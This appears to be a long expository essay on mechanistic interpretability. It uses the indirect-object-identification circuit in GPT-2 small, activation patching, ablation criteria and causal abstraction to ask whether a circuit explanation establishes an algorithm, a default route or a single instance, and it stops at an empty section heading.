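# What a circuit explanation of a neural network establishes: an algorithm, a default route, or one instance

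## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose as the source of a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal workings. Engineers specify how a network learns, but training adjusts its millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down how the finished network uses them. Circuit researchers try to work out afterwards which parts do a given job.

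*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to studies of image-recognition networks from around 2020, which described such networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers soon applied it to language models. One of the most studied results in language models is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The behaviour was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

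### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

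Two sorts of component read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at one token gives weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies something from the heavily weighted ones to its own position. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at a single position without reference to the others. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

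x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

where Attn(x) is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. At the top of the stack, the stream therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that every head and every MLP block has added. A last matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

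A head computes where it attends separately from what it copies. It forms a query at the position where it writes and compares this with a key at each position it can read from, and the match determines how much attention each position gets. It also forms a value at each position, which determines what it copies from there. An earlier head can therefore influence a later head by changing where the later one attends or what it copies, and the IOI circuit uses both methods.

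Since each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can draw the computation as a graph. The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output. Information only flows forward, so the graph has no loops. The graph is large even for small models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, an open research model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and 80,581 in Pythia-410m. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Wang and colleagues treated a head at one token position as a node, while other work uses whole heads, single neurons or learned features.

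### Activation patching

The graph shows which components could influence one another. Finding out which ones matter for a behaviour requires an intervention. The standard one is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the IOI prompt above, where "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" the subject, the runs are as follows.

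1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores the output of each head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same prompt with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The right completion is now "John". The researcher records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with its stored value from the clean run. Everything after that head computes as usual.

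The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect of the patch as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full. If the logit difference were 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the head would score 0.5. Repeating the third run for every head gives a map of the heads that matter for the difference between the two prompts.

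Copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions provide different evidence. Putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) shows whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose a component works only if heads A and B both deliver the right signal. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If the component needs only one of the two, denoising either head restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no visible effect, so a researcher who only noised one head at a time would miss both.

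The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the name of the indirect object and whether that name came first or second, so a head that carries either piece of information will show an effect. If the corrupted prompt instead opens with "John and Mary" and continues with "Mary gave", the name changes but the indirect object still comes first, so a head that carries only the position will show no effect. Patching does not detect components that respond identically to the original and corrupted prompts. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching supports no statement about the model's behaviour outside the prompts used.

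### Ablation and the three criteria

Researchers patch one head at a time to find candidates for the circuit. To test a whole circuit, they switch off the rest of the model and check whether the behaviour remains. Switching off a component is called ablation. It replaces the component's output with another value, which can come from several sources.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the ablated component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Resampling ablation, which is the same operation as noising, replaces the output with its value on another single input. Its advantage is that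 the substituted value is always one the network would produce itself.

With mean ablation, the reference set determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in a sentence where Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie gives the drink. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have removed too little. A name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so the average would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which helps with the task. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that ablation would not remove information about the sentence's grammar.

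They proposed three criteria, which most later work has adopted in some form. Let M be the full model and C a circuit. Running C on a prompt means ablating everything outside C and reading the resulting logits. Let F(C) be the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, averaged over the IOI prompts, and let F(M) be the same average for M.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, so that

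|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the story. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is faithful on its own, yet the model uses both.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where C ∖ K is the circuit with K also ablated and M ∖ K is the model with K ablated. In the imagined case, let K be the whole of one of the twin circuits. Ablating it leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the model carries on with the other twin, and the gap is large.

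Minimality rules out passengers. For every component v in C there should be some subset K of the remaining components for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large, meaning that v makes a difference at least once K has gone. The set K is necessary because a redundant component may show its effect only after its partners are out of action. Minimality in this sense is weaker than it sounds: it does not make the circuit the smallest one that works, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically make no such claim.

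Later authors often measure faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the network. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the word covers two aims. Some researchers want the components that help with the task; others want every component that affects it, including those that make the answer worse. The IOI circuit follows the more inclusive aim.

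### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Each template came in two orders. The correct name, the indirect object, comes first in the opening clause of ABBA prompts, as in the example with Mary and John, and second in BABA prompts. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and the indirect object's average probability was 49%.

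They then stated a procedure that is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names that have occurred in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They claimed that a circuit of attention heads implements this. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The table lists the heads by group. The label 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject, and END is the last token of the prompt.

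| Group | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S1 to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal at S2 by way of the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, attend to S2 and turn the name movers away from the subject |
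| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying once the regular name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. Ordinary patching couldn't isolate a head's direct effect, because changing one head changes everything downstream. They therefore introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen receiver and holds all other heads at their original values. They used it to test the direct route from every head to the logits. Corrupting that route for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while corrupting it for 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

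The researchers examined these heads separately to find out what they do. The name movers gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.59. The researchers also computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, but the researchers still had to explain why they attend to the indirect object.

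Path patching into the queries of the name movers led to four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Corrupting their influence made the name movers attend more to the subject, hence the label S-inhibition. These heads turned out to carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. By patching in outputs from prompts with one signal altered and the other intact, Wang and colleagues could weigh the two against each other. The resulting logit difference was close to

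2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much. The step "remove the repeated name" is thus mostly an instruction to avoid a place in the sentence, something the three-line procedure does not mention.

Wang and colleagues traced the values of the S-inhibition heads back one more stage and found the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. Other work had already shown that induction heads continue a repeated pattern, raising the probability of B after A B … A. In the IOI circuit they point to where the subject first occurred, and they depend on the previous token heads for this. Three heads in these groups (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurrier attention patterns, and the researchers labelled them "fuzzy". The researchers found the backup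 heads last, when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

With the attention heads outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference falls 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%. Hence the often-repeated figure that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. That percentage is a share of the raw logit difference and does not subtract a fully ablated baseline, so it is not on the same scale as the ratio in *MIB*. It also describes a circuit of attention heads in a model that keeps all its MLP blocks. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues left the role of those blocks to later work.

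Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, shifted the logit difference by 0.04, about 1% of the total. The circuit did worse on completeness. Subsets of heads chosen at random or by group gave small gaps, but a greedy search for damaging subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect. Those subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

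A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone establishes little. The simpler circuit keeps only 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token groups. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. It was less complete than the full circuit when the researchers knocked out random sets of heads or whole groups, although both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Because both circuits passed the faithfulness test on the same prompts, the researchers used other criteria to choose between them.

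Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a harmless sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. Errors increased as predicted, but the researchers acknowledged that such prompts were simple enough to find without a circuit. They also did not fully understand the model's behaviour on these prompts, since the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too, a pattern absent from the prompts they had analysed.

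### Automated search

Searching for a circuit by hand takes a long time, and several groups have automated the search. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and deleting it if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of running the model separately for each edge. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change there. Edge pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges can be removed. In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, attribution methods and learned masks of this sort were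 the best at locating circuits. All of these methods return a subgraph and a score. A person still has to work out what the parts do, for example that one head copies names and another suppresses them, and describe the whole as a procedure like the three-line one for IOI. Many studies that compare circuits omit this interpretation.

### From "a circuit" to "the circuit"

The title of the IOI paper refers to "a circuit", but the section that presents it is headed "Discovering the Circuit". Within a year, it had become normal to write "the circuit". Zhang and Nanda write of "the IOI circuit" and check variants of patching against its list of heads. When their single-head patching, scored by logit difference, flagged only one of the three name movers, they concluded that the method had missed critical parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues remark on this habit and the assumption behind it, that every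 pair of a model and a task has one stable circuit to be discovered.

That assumption has two parts. The first is that a circuit found on one set of prompts also accounts for the task on untested prompts, and the second is that no other circuit would have fit the evidence as well. A gap of 0.46 on fifteen templates establishes neither, and the 13-head circuit's smaller gap is a reason to doubt the second.

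## Three readings of a circuit claim

The sentence "this circuit performs IOI in GPT-2 small" can mean that the model follows the procedure shown in the circuit, that the model's signals normally pass through the circuit's attention heads, or only that these heads can produce the right names on the prompts tested. Each reading needs different evidence. The differences are easiest to see when we specify which inputs each reading covers, which interventions it allows and how much error it tolerates.

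### What a claim has to specify

Researchers rarely define the inputs formally. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a task in circuit research is a human concept such as addition, and a dataset of examples stands in for it. This makes it easy to confuse the discovery inputs, which are the prompts researchers used to find the circuit and usually to score it, with the task domain, which is every input the claim is about. Researchers have to fix the domain independently of the discovery inputs, or the claim will cover whatever the circuit happens to handle. For IOI, the discovery inputs come from fifteen templates. The domain could be those templates, or all English sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other.

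A circuit claim should state the intervention used to test it, because the intervention affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. The intervention can also fail to match the circuit's specification. Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit by its edges but scored it by ablating whole nodes, which leaves intact any edge between two of the circuit's heads, including edges that the circuit does not contain.

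A claim also needs an error bound, and it matters whether the bound applies to each input or to an average. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats faithfulness as a condition that a circuit either meets or fails, for example that the mean squared difference between its outputs and the model's stays below a threshold. The gap that Wang and colleagues used is the difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit whose logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would have a gap of zero.

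*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) is unusually explicit about the scope of its claims. It studies narrow tasks such as choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, limits its claim to 1,280 fixed prompts, and includes a counterexample from outside that set. It calls an edge necessary only relative to zero ablation and the rest of the retained circuit, and it does not claim that the original model lacks redundant mechanisms.

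### The readings in full

Let M(x) be the full model's logit difference on input x, and let C(x) be the logit difference after everything outside the circuit C is ablated by a stated method. Let S be the set of inputs used to find the circuit, D the task domain, and ε the largest error allowed.

The instance reading holds that the circuit shows one way to reproduce the behaviour on the discovery inputs, and no more:

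|average of M(x) over S − average of C(x) over S| ≤ ε

The statement describes what C can do when the rest of the model is removed. It does not establish whether the intact model relies on C or whether another circuit would do as well.

The default-route reading concerns the undisturbed model and a class of inputs K within D, such as all ABBA prompts. It holds that C meets two conditions for at least a share p of the inputs in K. First, C must be enough on its own, so that |M(x) − C(x)| ≤ ε. Second, the ordinary run must depend on C. To test this, a researcher freezes everything outside C at its ordinary values and replaces C's contribution with the one it makes on an input that has a different answer. The logit difference should then move by at least a stated amount δ. Freezing stops backup components from reacting, so other paths may exist without counting against the claim. In the imagined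 model with twin circuits, neither twin meets the second condition alone, because the other still supplies the answer, but the pair meets both conditions. The entire model meets them trivially, so the claim is informative only when C is small.

The share p quantifies "normally". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a similar share for components. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it extracts a circuit from the nodes with the highest attribution scores, then defines the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. This is a weaker requirement than having that share of prompts use the same route. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Each component appears in two thirds of them, so at that threshold the task's circuit is {a, b, c}, which none of the prompts has.

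The algorithm reading adds a procedure with named steps and intermediate values, such as "the repeated name". It holds that C reproduces the behaviour on S, as in the instance reading, and that the model follows the procedure on every input in D. The outputs of the model and the procedure should agree within ε on each of these inputs. They should still agree within ε whenever a researcher sets an intermediate value in the procedure to what it would be on another input in D and makes the matching change inside the network. Causal abstraction formalises this condition. The matching change may fall in different components for different inputs, because the claim is about the steps.

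*Algorithmic Mode*, a web page on standards of evidence for interpretability claims, requires a description precise enough for someone to re-implement the procedure, with an operation, an input and an output for each step. Saying that the duplicate token heads fire, then the S-inhibition heads, then the name movers doesn't meet this standard. Every transformer runs its layers in order, so the list contains no information about the procedure. An algorithmic description would also include what signal the duplicate token heads write and what the S-inhibition heads do with it.

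| Reading | Inputs covered | Interventions | Error | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The discovery inputs S | Ablate everything outside C | At most ε between averages | Where |
| Default route | At least a share p of a class K | Ablate everything outside C; replace C's contribution with the rest frozen | At most ε per input, and an effect of at least δ | Where |
| Algorithm | Every input in D, as well as C's performance on S | Ablate everything outside C; swap intermediate values | At most ε per input in D | Where and what |

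The readings thus differ in the range of inputs they cover and in whether they describe only where the computation happens or also what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between "where" and "what", and define a full explanation as a circuit together with a mapping from the states of its neurons to the variables of an algorithm. This distinction is independent of the range of inputs, so a researcher can state a procedure and claim it only for the discovery inputs, or locate a computation for the whole domain without knowing what it does.

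### Which reading implies which

The algorithm reading includes the instance reading and therefore implies it. The default-route reading also implies the instance reading, provided that the discovery inputs belong to K, the share p is 100%, and the ablation and error bound are the same. If every individual gap is at most ε, the gap between the averages is too. With a lower share, the discovery inputs might be the exceptions. The instance reading implies neither of the other two, because the model can perform well on S under ablation even if the intact model uses a different route, and it could follow a different procedure elsewhere in D.

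The algorithm reading does not imply that C is the default route, because a model can carry out the same procedure by several routes. For example, it might detect the repeated name with one group of heads in short sentences and another in long ones. "Output the name that is not repeated" would correctly describe both cases, but a circuit found on short sentences would be the usual route only for short sentences.

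Researchers can also identify a default route without knowing what procedure it carries out. At one stage of the IOI study, Wang and colleagues knew that three heads carried the name to the output but not why those heads attended to the right name. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) is a larger example. It finds that a model's ability to carry its arithmetic over from one format to another correlates with the overlap between its circuits for the two formats. This is useful information about where the computation happens, but the paper describes the result as statistical prediction and says that formal guarantees of correctness would require linking the components to the procedure they carry out. The terms for these two levels, implementation (the components) and algorithm (the procedure), come from the neuroscientist David Marr.

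### Two rules that agree on every ABBA prompt

One possible rule for the IOI task is to output the first name in the sentence, and another is to output the name that is not repeated.

| Prompt | Order | First name | Name not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | ABBA | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | BABA | John | Mary |

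The rules agree on every ABBA prompt, where the first name is the one that is not repeated, and disagree on every BABA prompt, where the first name is the repeated one.

Now suppose researchers search for a circuit on ABBA prompts alone, as some methods encourage. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) divides each prompt into labelled spans so that the search can treat the same head differently at different positions. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the method cannot evaluate ABBA and BABA prompts together if the subject and indirect object have separate labels.

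If the circuit matches the model on these prompts, the researchers have established the instance reading for ABBA. If the output also depends on the circuit when everything else stays frozen, they have evidence that the circuit is the default route for ABBA prompts. They have not established which rule the model follows, or anything about BABA prompts, and testing on fresh ABBA prompts would not do so. Haklay and colleagues use 500 examples to find a circuit and another 500 to score it, which guards against a circuit that works only for particular names. But the two rules agree on every ABBA prompt, and 100 names and 15 templates give 148,500 of them even before the places and objects vary.

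Interventions can distinguish between the rules only if the substituted values carry the right information. The corrupted prompt in the earlier patching example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", is a BABA prompt, so it lies outside the ABBA set. For this prompt, the first-name rule still gives "Mary", but the other rule gives "John". The prompts with three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used are also outside the ABBA set, because they repeat no name.

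If all the substituted values come from other ABBA prompts, the result depends on how the model represents the repetition. In one such prompt, Alice and Bob might go to the store and Bob might give the drink. If the model stores "the repeated name is Bob", copying that value into the prompt about Mary and John should disturb the answer, which would show that the model keeps track of repetition. If it stores "the repeated name came second", both prompts have the same value, so copying it changes nothing. A model that ignored repetition would give the same null result. In GPT-2 small, the main part of the S-inhibition signal concerns position, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also notes. Swapping values between ABBA prompts, or mean-ablating with an average over ABBA prompts, would leave that part unchanged.

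Once BABA prompts are added, the model's answers alone rule out the first-name rule. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the correct name on the mixed dataset, where the first-name rule would be right only on the ABBA prompts. But the mixed dataset does not distinguish between some other rules. Wang and colleagues describe the task in two ways. In their introduction, the model predicts the name that is not the subject of the last clause, while in their three-step procedure it removes every repeated name and outputs what is left. These rules give the same answer on all ABBA and BABA prompts and differ only on others, such as the prompts with extra repetitions of a name in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

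There is also evidence that GPT-2 small treats the two orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. The method works back from the output and identifies which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. When grouped by similarity, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA and a BABA cluster, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. The clusters shared many signals, but the name mover 9.9 received markedly different ones in each. In the representative BABA circuit, four heads marked the correct name as the "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attended to it because of that mark. For ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, that cue is useless, and the model relied on more general cues about sentence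 structure.

A circuit found on ABBA prompts alone would therefore miss a signal that matters on the other half of the dataset, even if it contained the right heads. Whether this amounts to one procedure over two routes or to two procedures depends on how finely we describe the steps. "Output the name that is not repeated" fits both clusters, while a description that mentions parallel pairs fits only BABA. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations of the signals suggestive rather than conclusive. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test for having a meaningful one.

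### Removing transistors from a known machine

It is hard to tell when a finding about a language model's parts has been taken to show more than it does, because nobody knows the model's true procedure in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, that was detailed enough to run early video games.

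One of their experiments imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain area does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled one at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed permanently on, and then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. A transistor counted as necessary for a game if the system failed to draw the game's first frame without it working normally. They report the following counts, which add up to one more than the number of transistors:

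| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

The 186 transistors in the third row form simple parts, such as adders, that any program may use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Whichever game is running, the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

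The claim that a transistor is "needed for this game" is true of one intervention and one test, in which the game does not reach its first frame with the transistor stuck on. This result does not show what the transistor computes or that its function is related to the game. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong among these three games may be essential to many games that nobody ran. The 1,565 transistors without an effect are not necessarily idle. The simulation covered little more than start-up, so some may matter only later in a game, and a different intervention, such as forcing transistors off, might produce a different list.

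The parallel with circuits is imperfect. Jonas and Kording tested whether single parts were necessary, while circuit researchers also test whether a group of parts is sufficient. Circuit researchers also use many prompts instead of three programs, and they can choose narrower tasks. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have meant more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, and IOI is closer to that than to a video game. But even with these improvements, a list of important parts doesn't explain the procedure they carry out. Finding a set of transistors that was necessary and sufficient for starting Donkey Kong would still not show that the processor works by reading, decoding and carrying out instructions in a cycle.

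### Two neighbouring questions

The three readings concern a single trained model, and whether different models share a circuit is a separate question. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in Pythia-160m group by the wording of the template, while those in GPT-2 small group by the order of the names. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names. Such differences are not evidence against a circuit claim about GPT-2 small. A match between models wouldn't confirm the claim either, since the same method could find the same partial route in both.

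The algorithm reading depends on the labels given to a circuit's parts, because its steps are built from them. A wrong label does not affect the instance and default-route readings, which concern only where the computation happens. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads do a different job from the one they are named for, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how they do it. They also list checks on the duplicate token heads that they omitted for lack of time. Even correct labels are not enough to establish the algorithm reading, because a head may do what its label describes on ABBA prompts and something else on other inputs.

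### Coverage and uniqueness

The usual evidence for a circuit does not establish the algorithm reading because it leaves two questions open. The coverage question is whether what holds on the inputs used to discover the circuit also holds on the rest of the task domain. The uniqueness question is whether other circuits or algorithms fit the same evidence equally well.

Coverage is a general problem in explaining behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a child who solves some instances of a reasoning task. An observer might suppose that the child has learned an algorithm that works for any instance. If the child then failed on new instances, the observer would conclude that the original test had not measured the ability in question. Observers see only a small sample of behaviour, and often have only a vague idea of what the task includes.

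For language models, the difficulty remains even with full access to the weights. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that there are too many prompts to enumerate, so researchers have to rely on finite samples of interventions. The number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the threshold in the claim. Showing that an error is below 0.5 takes about four times as many measurements when the true error is 0.4 as when it is 0.3. Even a very large sample must come from the whole domain to support a claim about it, so a sample of ABBA prompts is not enough.

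Samples also tend to omit prompts that the model answers wrongly. Haklay and colleagues kept only IOI prompts that the model answered correctly, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) filters its IOI data in the same way. But if a model follows a procedure, that procedure should produce its mistakes too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested this on IOI and other tasks, and found that the hand-built circuits and those from most automated methods often reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its specific wrong ones. Such circuits may explain how the model gets answers right, but they are poor evidence for a procedure that produces all its answers.

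More than one circuit or algorithm can explain the same behaviour. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, so researchers who call their circuit "the mechanism" rely on further choices about extraction and comparison. Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics to mean that only one explanation meets a given set of criteria. Requiring the smallest circuit does not guarantee identifiability. The strictest definition of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires that no faithful circuit have fewer parts, but two circuits can tie for the fewest.

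Testing a wider range of inputs sometimes leaves only one explanation that fits. The first-name rule and its rival fit the ABBA prompts equally well, but a single BABA prompt distinguishes them. More inputs cannot distinguish two identical circuits running in parallel, because both give the same output on every input in the domain. Researchers would have to intervene inside the model to discover that it uses both.

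## When a network counts as running an algorithm

The algorithm reading assumes there is a fact about which procedure a network follows. Nobody chose a trained network's procedure in advance, as engineers do for a pocket calculator, so a researcher who attributes an algorithm to the network needs a way to test that claim.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that suits its purpose, for example that it adds three numbers. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding the first two and then the third. The implementation level concerns the physical parts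 that carry out those steps.

Researchers know the implementation level of a neural network almost completely, because they have every weight and can repeat every multiplication. They also know a good deal about the computational level, because they can run the network and look at its answers. The algorithmic level is hard to determine, since different procedures can give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement in outputs, from "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the intermediate states in the explanation to closely match the model's at each layer.

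An algorithm has a variable such as "the sum so far", while a network has a vector of hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Any claim that the two match depends on a rule for reading the variable off the vector.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what such a rule has to achieve. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard use it to define when a system implements a computation. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides some of these functions, for instance by holding a variable at 1 whatever its inputs are. Running the model on a particular input also counts as an intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

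Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). The account needs two maps. The map τ takes a complete state of the network to a state of the algorithm, and the map ω takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Write run(L, i) for the values that all the variables in L take under intervention i. The requirement is that

τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

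for every intervention i that ω covers. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place, which mathematicians express by saying that the operations commute. If they do, the algorithm correctly predicts what the network does and also what it would do under each of these interventions.

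This condition alone allows very tangled maps, so researchers usually require more. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables. The groups don't overlap, and each variable's value depends only on its group. One example in the paper is a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether the two inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Two hidden units compute the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Their values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the two units together correspond to the variable "the first two inputs match", although neither does alone.

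Networks that learn from data rarely divide up so neatly. Geiger and other colleagues found no suitable groups of neurons for this algorithm in a trained network. They did find the algorithm after rotating a hidden layer's space so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons. Under the definition of implementation, the researcher therefore first re-describes the network's states with a reversible function, called a translation, and then groups the new coordinates. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. The definition doesn't specify which translations to permit.

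A network can implement several algorithms at once without conflict, because some descriptions are more detailed than others. For example, "gradient descent" and "gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001" can both be true of the same program. Having several algorithms is a problem when their intermediate steps are incompatible.

### An interchange intervention by hand

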